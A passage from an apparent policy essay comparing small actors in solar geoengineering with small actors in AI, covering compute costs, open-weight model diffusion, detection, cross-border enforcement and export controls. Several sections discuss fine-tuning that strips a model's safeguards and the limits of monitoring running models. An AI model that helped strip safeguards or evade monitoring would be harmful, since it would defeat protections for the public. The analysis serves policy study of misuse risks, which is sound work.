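The availability of chips can matter as much as their price. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of AI chip in early 2026, and that customers who already had chips would not give them up. A startup with enough money for a training run could therefore have been unable to rent the chips for it. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI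 prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that prices for chip rental and for AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for their models, moved in opposite directions during 2026. The cost of training a model is therefore a poor guide to the price of using it.

To compare the two fields, the table shows what the money raised by the two climate startups would buy if spent on balloons, at Reynolds and Wagner's $5 per kilogram, or on rented H100s. The last row does the same for the $5 billion balloon programme.

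| Money | Sulfur dioxide delivered | Cooling | Computation it would buy instead (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million (Make Sunsets' venture capital) | 240 tonnes | 0.00002°C | 6 × 10²³ |
| $75 million (Stardust) | 15,000 tonnes | 0.0015°C | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| $5 billion | 1 million tonnes | 0.1°C | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Make Sunsets' money would pay for a training run at six times the European compute threshold for a general-purpose model. Stardust's would pay for one at four times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, but below California's threshold. Neither sum would noticeably change the climate. The comparison is limited because crossing a legal threshold does not necessarily cause harm. A model trained on 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount Make Sunsets could afford, would be much weaker than the best models and most likely harmless.

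How weak a small team's model would be depends on the training methods. If better algorithms have kept cutting the necessary computation at the rate Scher and colleagues estimated since DeepSeek-R1 came out in early 2025, a team using the best methods at the end of 2026 might match R1 with about an eighth of the computation, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $950,000. Make Sunsets raised more than that. But most small teams would probably do worse, because they would need good training data and knowledge of the best methods, some of which companies keep secret.

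Matching the best model of the day is much harder for a small actor than it was in 2019, when two graduate students were able to train their own version of OpenAI's largest GPT-2 within about six months of its announcement. Doing the same now for a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would require at least $190 million of computing. Small actors are therefore less likely to produce a dangerous model by training one from scratch, and more likely to do so by starting from a model that a large company has published.

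### Starting from someone else's model

How much a small developer can do this way depends on how good the published models are. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, says that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by only 6–12 months in recent years. This is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it could hide large differences between kinds of task. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that the gap had not widened by then.

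The lag gives a rough idea of when a dangerous ability might reach the public. The same essay cites tests in which the best closed models outperformed virologists on practical laboratory questions, and a January 2026 study that described models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop biological weapons. If open models followed 6–12 months behind, they would reach the same point between July 2026 and January 2027. This assumes that open developers publish their models with such knowledge intact, and nobody can rely on all of them to remove it or withhold the models.

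The ten-person firm spends about $1,100 on computing to alter a model that cost about $460 million to train. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and make a model better at a narrow task, but a small amount usually adds little to its general ability, so the firm's version is about as capable as the original.

Distributing a model is also cheap, whereas a balloonist has to pay to lift every extra gram. At two bytes per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Users run it on their own computers, so the publisher's costs don't grow with the number of users.

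One person's contribution is easier to replace in AI than in climate intervention. A second balloon cools the Earth as much as the first, but a second upload of the same altered model adds almost nothing, because anyone who wanted it already has it. If 50 people would each have published a similar version within a month, the first made it available only a few days sooner. Most fine-tuners therefore matter much less than how widely their files spread would suggest. The exceptions are people who do something others can't easily repeat, perhaps because they have rare data or skills, or have stolen a model that its developer meant to keep private.

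A rare small developer could matter far more than any balloonist, even though the average one may matter no more than the average balloonist. A regulator would learn little about this danger from a count of past incidents, because one very harmful release could still follow thousands of harmless ones.

### When the flights stop

Sulfur leaves the stratosphere without anyone's help. With an average lifetime of a year and a half, the fraction still aloft t years after the last flight is about

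e^(−t/1.5).

Roughly half of the sulfur is still aloft after one year, 14% after three years and 4% after five. If Make Sunsets launched a balloon today and ran out of money after the 13 months that Kloosterman reported, about half of that balloon's sulfur would still be aloft when the firm closed.

For a large programme, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. Reflecting sunlight offsets the warming from greenhouse gases but does not remove the gases, so the warming returns once the reflective particles fall out of the air. Poulin lists this among the main risks of the technology and calls it termination shock. Suppose a programme had been keeping the world 1°C cooler. If it stopped, much of that warming could arrive within a few years, leaving farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt. At the present rate, the world takes more than 40 years to warm by that much.

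The size of a termination shock depends on how much warming was being masked. If the 100 million balloons stopped, about 0.1°C of warming would return, equal to four to five years of ordinary warming. If Make Sunsets stopped, the temperature change would be too small to detect. An actor too small to cool the planet can't cause a termination shock, so this danger isn't a reason to restrict balloonists.

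A government that came to depend on Stardust could have reason to worry. The company has about 25 scientists and engineers, and it might go bankrupt, lose a lawsuit or raise its prices after the programme had grown too large to stop safely. A sensible government would insist, before the first flight, on knowing how to make the particles and having another factory able to produce them, because it would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

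Reynolds and Wagner think a programme run by many small groups would be less likely to end suddenly, because the others could continue if one dropped out. This is probably true when groups fail separately, for example through bankruptcy. It is less convincing if all the groups take instructions from one online platform, which Reynolds and Wagner themselves say hackers or governments might manipulate, or if they all need the same scarce helium. If the programme turned out to be harmful, it would also be harder to end, because its opponents would have to persuade or stop every group.

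Any harm the particles cause remains after they are gone. If a badly placed release weakened the rains for one season, the crops that failed would still be lost. Climate intervention is reversible in the sense that the harm stops growing within a few years, which is still much better than harm that can continue indefinitely.

### Copies that outlast their publisher

A publisher who regrets releasing a model can delete the original file and ask other websites to delete theirs, but copies remain on other people's computers. If 100,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% of them delete it, a thousand still have copies, and any of them can put it back online. Deletion still makes the model harder to find, which may put off casual users but won't stop determined ones.

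The people who keep a model can also improve it. They can fine-tune a two-year-old file as easily as a new one, using data and training methods that nobody had at release, and they can connect it to newer software, such as a program that searches the web or runs code. A safety test before release therefore measures only what the testers could get the model to do with the methods of the time. A regulator who would refuse a model at one level of ability should leave a margin of safety and begin to hesitate somewhat below that level, because nobody can withdraw the weights if later methods bring the model up to it.

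Hardware limits what people can do with their copies. To answer a question at a reasonable speed, a computer needs to hold the weights in fast memory. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 13 chips, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. Spheron, which rents out chips, found from sellers' listings that an H100 cost $25,000–35,000 in July 2026 (*NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026*, 2026). Sixteen would cost $400,000–560,000, not including the servers, and very few individuals will spend that much to run a chatbot at home.

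But they can rent the chips instead of buying them. At $2.74 an hour each, 16 H100s cost about $44 an hour, or roughly $7,400 a week. Someone who wanted a few days of expert advice could afford that, but running thousands of copies of the model at once, perhaps to send fraudulent messages to millions of people, would take a much larger budget. The cost of hardware is therefore a better defence against large-scale misuse than against a single person with a dangerous question. It is no defence against misuse of small models, since an ordinary computer with enough memory can run the 7-billion-weight model.

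Another reason to worry less is that newer models overtake old ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made a strong version of this argument in an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He thought that in 2028 some minor lab might publish a model as good as the best one from February 2027. He expected that by then governments and companies would have vastly more capable systems, which would probably discover a terrorist group using the minor lab's model to build a weapon. If they failed to prevent the attack, they would at least know how to limit the damage. Kokotajlo said he was not confident of this.

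The essay gives two main reasons to doubt the defence. It would require a government to watch AI users worldwide and intervene in other countries, which most governments would resist and no single one could easily arrange. It also assumes that very powerful defensive systems will arrive before the dangerous abilities do, but early signs of models that could help with biological weapons had already appeared by February 2026.

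Kokotajlo's argument is more persuasive for software than for biology. In software, defenders with newer models can fix flaws before anyone exploits them with an older one. But a model that can explain how to make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out. It becomes less dangerous only if somebody has used the time in between to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines. With a lag of 6–12 months, defenders have at most about a year after the best closed models gain such an ability, and less if they are slow to recognise it.

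## Whether the act can be detected

Defenders can use the months before a dangerous ability spreads only if they know it is coming, and a permit rule achieves little if people can break it unnoticed. An authority might notice someone's preparations, see the act itself, measure its effect, or work out afterwards who was responsible. It can succeed at some of these and fail at others. A government might know that somebody has released sulfur but not who did it, or it might know who has the equipment but not whether they have used it.

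### A fleet would be hard to hide

Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, concluded that a large cooling programme would involve far too much flying to stay secret, even in its first year. Their imagined programme starts in 2033 and offsets half of the further increase in human-caused heating from then on. The operator would first have to develop a suitable aircraft, which would normally take about seven years. In the first year, eight aircraft would make about 4,000 flights, or 11 a day, and release 200,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide. By the fifteenth year, 95 aircraft would make about 60,000 flights. Several governments would probably have to cooperate, because the best places to release the gas are around 15 and 30 degrees north and south of the equator, and no single country covers that range.

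That first year of flights would cool the world by only about 0.02°C, less than the normal variation from one year to the next. Outsiders would therefore see the aircraft long before they could measure any change in the climate.

In 2021 Smith and a different co-author went further, arguing that covert deployment was no longer a good reason to restrict research. They estimated that cooling the world by 1°C would take about 150 aircraft, thousands of employees and a long supply chain, all of which intelligence services and commercial satellites could observe. Even a programme to cool one region would need a quarter to half as much activity. Their argument is convincing for programmes that would substantially alter the climate, but it doesn't apply to smaller ones.

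An act is also harder to hide when more people know about it. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, two people have a 98% chance of keeping it for the year, and a thousand people have about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Make Sunsets has two people, while a fleet needs thousands.

In *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) concluded that civilians could reliably detect someone else's program well before it changed their climate, by sighting the aircraft or by using satellites that already monitor sulfur from individual sources. But they accept that someone could easily carry out a small experiment in secret.

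### Many small launches

Reynolds and Wagner point out that balloon launches by many private groups would be harder to trace than a fleet. Remote surveillance could still detect many of them, and governments could watch sales of high-altitude balloons, helium and sulfur dioxide.

A campaign large enough to matter would be easy to notice, even though individual launchers are hard to find. If each balloon carried Make Sunsets' largest load, cooling the world by 0.1°C would take more than 500 million flights a year, or about 1.4 million a day. A surveillance system that detected only one launch in 10,000 would still find about 140 a day, but it would have less than a 1% chance of detecting any of the roughly 70 balloons that Make Sunsets launches in a year.

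### Why a tiny release leaves no mark on the climate

Global temperature varies by roughly 0.1°C from year to year for natural reasons. Averaging over more years reduces this noise, but slowly. If the random yearly variation is s, the average of n years still varies by about s/√n. To stand out clearly, a steady cooling of d should be at least twice that, so the number of years needed is roughly

n = (2s/d)².

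With s at 0.1°C, a cooling of 0.1°C would take about four years to detect, and one of 0.02°C would take about a century. The hundred-millionth of a degree of cooling from all of Make Sunsets' releases would take about 400 trillion years to detect, even if the firm could sustain it for that long.

This calculation leaves out greenhouse warming, volcanoes and the slow response of the oceans, which all make detection harder. In a thesis based on a climate model, Lo found that scientists could detect the global cooling from 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year within ten years, though the result depended on how they filtered out the noise.

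Linking a release to a particular drought or flood would be harder still. Yahav and colleagues therefore suggest that governments measure the layer of particles and calculate its cooling effect from the particles' size, mass, altitude and latitude. Governments could then check whether an operator had kept to an agreed limit without having to prove that the operator had caused a particular storm.

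### What new monitoring would add

The United States has been building a system to detect releases too small for existing satellites. The New York Times article *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (Flavelle, 2024) describes balloons that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sends about 17 miles up. Each carries a device that draws in air and shines a laser through it to count and size the particles. Scientists need several years of readings to learn what is normal before they can look for unusual increases. If they found one, a NASA aircraft could take a more sensitive instrument to the plume within about three weeks, at a cost of $1–1.5 million. Sandia National Laboratories has developed software that works backwards from a plume to estimate its size and where and when it began. According to Flavelle, the country was still years from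 being ready to detect geoengineering.

By August 2026 the network had grown to eight regular launch sites, from Alaska to the South Pole, according to *Global and systematic stratospheric aerosol number and size distributions* (Smith, Baron and colleagues, 2026). The site in Boulder, Colorado, launches a balloon every two or three weeks, but the others aim for one a quarter. Volcanoes, wildfires and dust storms keep disturbing the stratosphere, so it is hard even to define its normal state.

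These instruments would almost certainly miss Make Sunsets' releases. The aircraft's instrument can measure sulfur dioxide at one part per trillion. If the 0.9 kg from an average balloon spread evenly through a block of air 100 km square and 1 km deep, at an altitude of 20 km, the concentration would be about half a part per trillion. Sulfur dioxide from natural sources would make the release even harder to identify.

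Better satellites might detect medium-sized releases. Modelling in 2026 suggested that a proposed type of infrared instrument could pick up releases of a few tonnes to a few tens of tonnes of sulfur dioxide within hours or days. That might be enough to catch the five-tonne business-jet stunt described earlier. But Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure* estimates that new satellites generally take more than five years from their first large-scale funding to launch, or about three and a half for one instrument that is nearly ready. Proposed 2027 cuts to NOAA's research office, reported in Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*, could affect the balloon network.

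None of these methods identifies a culprit with certainty once winds have mixed material from different sources. Yahav and colleagues propose chemical tags to solve this. Each batch would carry a publicly declared combination of trace elements or isotopes, and a second signature, known only to accredited laboratories, that identifies the factory. An inspector could then tell whose particles were in a sample. Unmarked particles would show that someone outside the scheme had released material, but not who.

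Stardust has a commercial interest in this idea. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, which Doron Kushnir and three co-authors published on the legal website Lawfare in December 2026, presents engineered particles as a way to build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Kushnir and two co-authors, Yahav and Amyad Spector, work for Stardust, and *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* identifies Spector as a co-founder. The other co-author, Matthew Waxman, is a law professor at Columbia University. The three Stardust researchers also helped write Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), which proposes safety and control requirements for any system of this kind. Its lead author is Eli Waxman, another Stardust founder, and the requirements guide the company's own work. The marking scheme may still be a good one, but it depends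 on solid particles, so a government that insisted on it would rule out sulfur and favour the kind of product Stardust hopes to sell.

### What a large training run reveals

The 25,000 H100 chips that would reach California's threshold in four months are hard to acquire and run unnoticed. If a company buys them, the manufacturer and distributors know about the order. Each chip uses about 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling equipment, so 25,000 draw about 35 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 29,000 American homes. The electricity company has to agree to supply this power, local officials may have to approve the building, and satellites can photograph the site.

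If the company rents the chips instead, the cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long. It may also be able to recognise training from the pattern of use. A large run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, whereas demand for a service that answers customers' questions tends to vary with the time of day.

A data centre reveals less about its owner's intentions than Smith and Wagner's fleet of high-altitude tankers would. The tankers would have only one purpose, whereas a company can use the same chips to train a language model, serve customers or search for new drugs. Power use and chip orders show that someone is doing a lot of computing, but not whether the resulting model will be able to explain how to make a pathogen. To find that out, a regulator would have to test the model or inspect the training data.

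### Why small runs and fine-tuning are hard to see

A startup could train the 7-billion-weight model described earlier in about nine days on 256 H100s. The chips would draw about 360 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket and nothing unusual for a data centre. The ten-person firm's fine-tuning job takes less than two hours on the same number of chips and uses about 590 kilowatt-hours, as much electricity as an average American home uses in 20 days. That job would take up 420 of the 2.4 million chip-hours that a cloud company with 100,000 H100s can sell in a day.

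The cloud company would still have a record of the customer and the payment, which could help an investigator later. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to make computing providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. Such checks work better for large customers with long jobs than for enormous numbers of small requests. They also don't reveal what a customer is doing, and someone who fine-tunes a small model on a home computer has no cloud account to check.

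When few fine-tuning jobs are harmful, even a fairly accurate automatic screening program can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a provider handles 20,000 jobs and ten of them are meant to remove a model's safeguards for harmful purposes. A program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 209 alerts, only nine of them real. Staff could check 209 jobs by hand, but they could not check all the alerts from 20 million jobs unless the program made far fewer mistakes. Customers might also reasonably object to having strangers read their data.

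### Published weights and private use

Publishing weights is much easier to detect than producing them. A public upload has a date and an account name, and anyone can download the file and test it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an investigator can often identify the original model by comparing the two files. The uploader may be harder to identify, because the account need not be in a real name.

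A regulator could monitor public uploads quite cheaply. If a basic safety test took one H100 an hour, testing all 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face would cost about $550,000 at $2.74 an hour. The largest models would need more chips, but testing would still cost far less than hiring the 900 inspectors needed to examine each model by hand. Standard tests would miss some damaged safeguards, but the main weakness is that an upload becomes visible just as other people can start copying it, whereas a fleet of aircraft gives years of warning.

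Private use of a downloaded model may never be detected, because nobody else sees the questions or answers when someone runs it at home. The first sign of misuse may be a crime, and even then the police may be unable to tell whether the criminal used a model, or which one.

Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement that authorities could apply while a model is in use, such as reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, though not always in a form reliable enough for a regulator. The ratings depend partly on judgment. A second person rated seven of the methods, giving the same rating as Ansari on five and differing by one step on a four-point scale on the other two.

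That result holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill. Ansari found no method adequate against a highly capable state. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls inside a model, although controls on the platform that hosts it may survive. The ratings are for models run by large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on people's own computers as a gap in coverage. These methods therefore help least with the small actors who are hardest to detect, because they work best where a company can already monitor its customers.

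Hardware checks follow a similar pattern. An earlier study by Ansari rated 20 chip-based methods, and *Beyond Training* concludes that under some conditions they could do the same job as checks on a running model. Gomes proposes tamper-resistant training records, which could help show whether a company had declared its large runs honestly, but a short job on a few ordinary chips would leave much less to record.

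The table compares the two fields.

| What an authority might detect | Large aircraft programme | A few balloons | Large training run | Fine-tuning by a small actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Years of aircraft development and work on bases | Small purchases of balloons, helium and gas | Chip orders, construction and a large power supply | A dataset and perhaps a short chip rental |
| The act | Thousands of flights a year and sulfur plumes that satellites can see | Little, unless someone sees the launch or the operator reports it | Months of heavy computing | Almost nothing in private, but publication is easy to see |
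| The effect | A thicker particle layer, then measurable cooling after some years | Nothing measurable | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities if the company gives access | Anyone can test a published file, but private misuse may appear only as a crime |
| Who did it | Aircraft and bases point to the operator | Very hard to establish once the gas has mixed | Usually clear from ownership and cloud records | An account name or payment record, if there is one |

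### Known operators wanted people to know

Make Sunsets revealed its own activities; no satellite or sampling balloon detected them. Iseman launched the first two balloons in Mexico in April 2022, and the public heard about them only late that year. Legal Planet's *A Dangerous Disruption* (2023) says that the firm had announced itself in an online geoengineering group before the press reported on it, and that each balloon had released only a few grams of gas. The firm was already selling credits by then, so it needed customers to know about it. American agencies now get most of their reports of its flights from Iseman. If he had told nobody about the launches in Mexico, the country would probably never have known.

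Stardust was much more secretive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that few outsiders knew much about the company, and that a report by Pasztor, a former Stardust consultant, gave a rare view inside. According to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying Stardust's technology. But the company could not stay hidden forever, because it needed investors and wants governments to buy its system. Russ George needed a ship and 100 tons of iron, which are harder to hide than a balloon.

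Other operators may have no such reason to come forward. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) counted at least three private firms besides Stardust that were to some degree in public view, and said there might be others that were not. Jezebel's *Does It Make Sense to Treat Solar Geoengineering Like Nuclear Weapons Testing?* suggests that people who hope to save the planet will advertise, while someone who fears giving polluters an excuse to keep polluting might prefer secrecy. It also speculates that secret research programmes exist.

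Even a small difference in how often operators come to light can badly distort the record, and the difference between those who want attention and those who don't may be large. Suppose the public learns about 90% of operators who want attention and 5% of those who don't. If it knows of nine attention-seekers and one quiet operator, the best estimate is that there are really 10 attention-seekers and 20 quiet operators. Quiet operators would then be two thirds of the total but only a tenth of the known cases. Nobody knows the actual percentages, so the three climate cases can't show how common secret releases are or how quiet operators behave. People who launch to start an argument may be more reckless than quiet operators, but they may also be more willing to answer a regulator's letter.

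This ignorance is tolerable in the climate case because satellites would probably have detected the sulfur if secret operators' combined releases had been large enough to change the climate. But with AI, a single person using an altered model in private might do serious harm without any earlier sign of it.

The known small developers are also a biased sample. Gokaslan and Cohen became known because they published their copy of GPT-2, and Leahy because he said he planned to publish his. People who upload models usually want others to use them, and many want credit, but someone who alters a model to commit fraud or develop a weapon wants neither. The climate cases are therefore more informative about developers who publish than about people who misuse models privately.

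Companies that run their own models could provide some evidence about the second group by reporting how many accounts they block for seeking dangerous help. Those figures would not include people who used downloaded models instead, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to use them.

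## Whose law applies when an actor can move

Identifying a careless operator helps a government only if it can enforce its law against that operator. Mexico knew who had launched the first Make Sunsets balloons, because Iseman had told a journalist. But the firm could work from a camper van, and it carried out three launches in Nevada within six weeks of Mexico's objection.

### What Mexico announced

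Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, responded to the launches on 13 January 2023 in a joint press release with the national science council, *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023). Officials promised "a strategy to prohibit these practices" throughout the country. They relied on the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. They also cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity.

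The firm's answers were confusing. Iseman had first described two balloons, then told another newspaper there had been only one. In a blog post, the firm promised to "cease its operations in Mexico (if there were any)", Gizmodo reported. *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (De la Garza, 2023) reported that the firm would stop launching in Mexico until it could work with officials there. On 21 February the firm announced the three launches near Reno.

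Mexico's response, usually called a ban, was a press release, which creates no offence and sets no penalty. To bind private companies, the government would normally publish an official standard in its gazette after public comment. The ministry said in March 2023 that it was preparing one, but it had set no date, according to Garrison (2023), in *How two weather balloons led Mexico to ban solar geoengineering*. Later accounts disagree. *Regulating the Unthinkable* (Alemanno and Sugiyama, 2026) says that Mexico banned the experiments, while SRM360 describes only an announced intention to ban them. Make Sunsets left because Mexico threatened to legislate, but the ban probably never became binding law, as there is no sign that the standard was ever published.

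A binding rule would have been hard to draft. Officials promised to stop "any large-scale practice", which hardly describes two balloons holding a few grams of gas. David Keith told Garrison that a ban would be unenforceable because every commercial flight puts sulfur in the stratosphere. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by defining the offence by its purpose, since airlines don't burn fuel to cool the planet. Purpose would be easy to prove against a firm that sells cooling credits, but much harder against someone who launches in secret.

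### What the United States asks for

American law already uses a definition of this kind. Under a 1971 statute, anyone who intends to change the composition, behaviour or dynamics of the atmosphere must report the activity to NOAA before starting. NOAA told Garrison that Make Sunsets had not reported the Nevada launches. Iseman had sought clearance from the aviation regulator without mentioning sulfur dioxide, and said he knew of no rule requiring him to. The firm later began filing reports.

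The statute requires operators only to report. They don't have to show that the release is safe, carry insurance, consult people who might be affected or wait for an answer, and NOAA can't refuse permission. The statute also covers only activity in the United States, so it did not apply to the Mexican launches, even though an American carried them out. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* calls the American position a "grey zone", in which NOAA has limited authority, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates emissions, and no federal statute deals specifically with reflecting sunlight. The EPA has since questioned the firm, and a few states have passed their own bans.

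### What the move cost

Moving seems to have hurt Make Sunsets very little. Iseman told Garrison that he chose Mexico because particles released near the tropics stay up longer and cool more, and because he had a truck and camper in Baja California. Nevada is farther north, so each gram released there probably cools slightly less. But the firm sells its credits by the gram, so this did not reduce its income. It needed little besides balloons, helium and sulfur dioxide, which it could also get in the United States.

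Make Sunsets launched at most two balloons in Mexico and has launched more than 160 since. Mexico's announcement therefore moved the firm's activity without reducing it. Nobody can say whether the firm would have launched more or fewer balloons if Mexico had ignored it, and the dispute may have brought in customers. Mexico stopped the launches on its own territory, as it had the clearest right to demand. But a launch "could happen literally next door," as Janos Pasztor told Garrison, and Mexico gained no physical protection because winds spread the gas just as widely from Nevada.

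The case is a poor test of how easily a firm could move a second time. Make Sunsets moved back to the United States, where it already had investors and customers and its founders could work without a visa. If the United States had also expelled it, the firm would have had to start again in an unfamiliar country, and its two founders, who had little money, might have given up.

### A private act between treaties

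Mexico had hoped to use the 2010 biodiversity decision to enforce its ban and to persuade other countries to adopt bans. In that decision, members of the biodiversity convention asked governments to avoid geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is enough science to justify it, except for small scientific experiments. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

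Other treaties cover parts of the problem. The ENMOD convention restricts hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another state. Just Security notes that no country has ever lodged a complaint under it, and it is hard to call a startup hostile when it believes it is helping the planet. An amendment to the rules on dumping at sea would cover iron dumping like Russ George's, but few countries have ratified it and it doesn't apply to balloons. Sulfur particles can damage the ozone layer, but the ozone treaties don't control sulfur dioxide.

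Alemanno and Sugiyama discuss a study by Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta that separates governance "gaps", where no rule covers a harm, from "deficits", where countries have not joined or do not enforce an existing rule. The study concludes that the gaps are smaller than people often say, because existing institutions cover ozone, weather, biodiversity, security and human rights. This finding is useful to anyone planning a new treaty, but it makes little difference to a two-person firm, which can launch a balloon as easily under an unenforced treaty as without one.

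The most general rule requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. Under this rule, the United States could owe Mexico a duty to control a startup in Nevada. But the harm from a kilogram of sulfur dioxide is far too small to count as significant. A much larger release might cause significant harm, but Mexico would have to link it to a particular drought. Any claim would also be against the American government, not the firm. Martin and Moore (2025) conclude that international law only weakly constrains unilateral deployment. They think some non-state actors could afford it, and they fear that a threatened state might respond with force.

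Just Security also warns that a private operator could launch from the high seas, outside any government's control. This is slightly overstated, because a ship remains subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and governments can regulate their own citizens abroad, as many do for bribery. Both kinds of law could apply to Make Sunsets if it launched from a ship, but a government would first have to write the rule, and a shipowner can register the ship in a country without one.

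Countries can make moving less attractive by adopting similar rules. In June 2026, a committee of the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, whose members come from 23 countries, asked for a model climate law with provisions on geoengineering. Legal Planet's *Legislating Sunlight Reflection in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) suggests that legislators define which outdoor experiments need a permit, and that they require monitoring and a plan for stopping the experiments. A model law takes effect only in countries whose parliaments adopt it, and even if all 23 did, a firm could still move to a place outside them, such as Nevada.

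### One model in four countries

AI can involve more countries at once, because people in different countries can take each step. Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, and an American website hosts the file. Someone in Brazil downloads it, removes the safeguards and uploads the altered version to the same website. A criminal in Australia then uses that version to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

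China has the most power before publication. It can require tests, forbid the release or punish the lab for ignoring an order. Afterwards it can make the lab delete its own copy, but it has no authority over copies in other countries.

The United States can order the website to remove both files and hand over its records of the Brazilian account. It can't compel a lab in China to explain how it trained the model, and people who have already downloaded the files will keep them.

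Brazil can question the person who altered the model and seize the computer, but it can prosecute only if Brazilian law makes the alteration or the upload an offence. If the person rented chips from an American cloud company, Brazilian police would probably need American help to get the company's records.

Australia can arrest the criminal and has the clearest offence to prosecute. To try the person in Brazil who removed the model's safeguards, it would have to request extradition, which countries usually grant only when the conduct is a crime in both places. Removing safeguards is rarely a crime, so the request would probably fail unless Australia could show that the person meant to help attackers.

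The first three people may not have broken any law, and the country that suffered the harm has no authority over them. Make Sunsets was easier to deal with because one firm bought the gas, filled the balloons and launched them from a single place.

The lab in this example is Chinese because the strongest open-weight models now come from China. This weakens the case for putting a strict duty on the original developer. An American licensing law can keep an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but not a lab in Beijing. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, but a fine is hard to collect from a lab with no European business.

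American practice has been even looser. In August, Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both this exemption and a ban, and argues that developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. That requirement would work for American labs, but it would work for Chinese labs only if China adopted a similar rule or the labs wanted something the United States could withhold.

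### Export controls

Governments usually withhold sensitive products and technology through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending them to certain people or countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of some advanced closed models, but Gomes points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. American export law generally doesn't cover published information, since a licence does little once anyone can read the material.

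Events in 2026 showed that a closed model is much easier to control than one people can download. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, including those the government had no wish to stop. Nobody could have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

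In November the government tightened its control over one of these, computing power. Chinese companies could use restricted American chips by renting them in other countries, and the Commerce Department's export bureau said it wanted to stop this (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials also feared that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand would pass advanced chips on, so the rule requires licences for chips going to those countries, with exceptions for some American-owned customers.

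The November rule deals with relocation more directly than anything in the climate case. A Chinese lab can't escape it by renting a data centre in Malaysia, because its remote-access provision depends on where the customer's parent company is based, whereas Mexico's planned standard would have depended on where the balloon took off. But the provision is aimed at large customers. The ten-person firm that altered a chemistry model needed only 420 chip-hours, which no regulator is likely to call significant. Even if one did, the provision would cover the firm only if its headquarters or parent company were in China or another embargoed country.

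Some analysts think controls on the open models themselves would do more harm than good. According to an article in Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls could push developers into countries with looser rules and make it harder to see where models go. Make Sunsets likewise moved to a country with looser rules, but its flights became easier to follow after it reached Nevada and began to file reports.

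### What a ban would have to forbid

In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which step the ban forbids:

- Publishing. The United States could enforce this against American labs. Another Just Security article argues that it would mainly push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and startups can't build their own or afford to depend on expensive closed ones.

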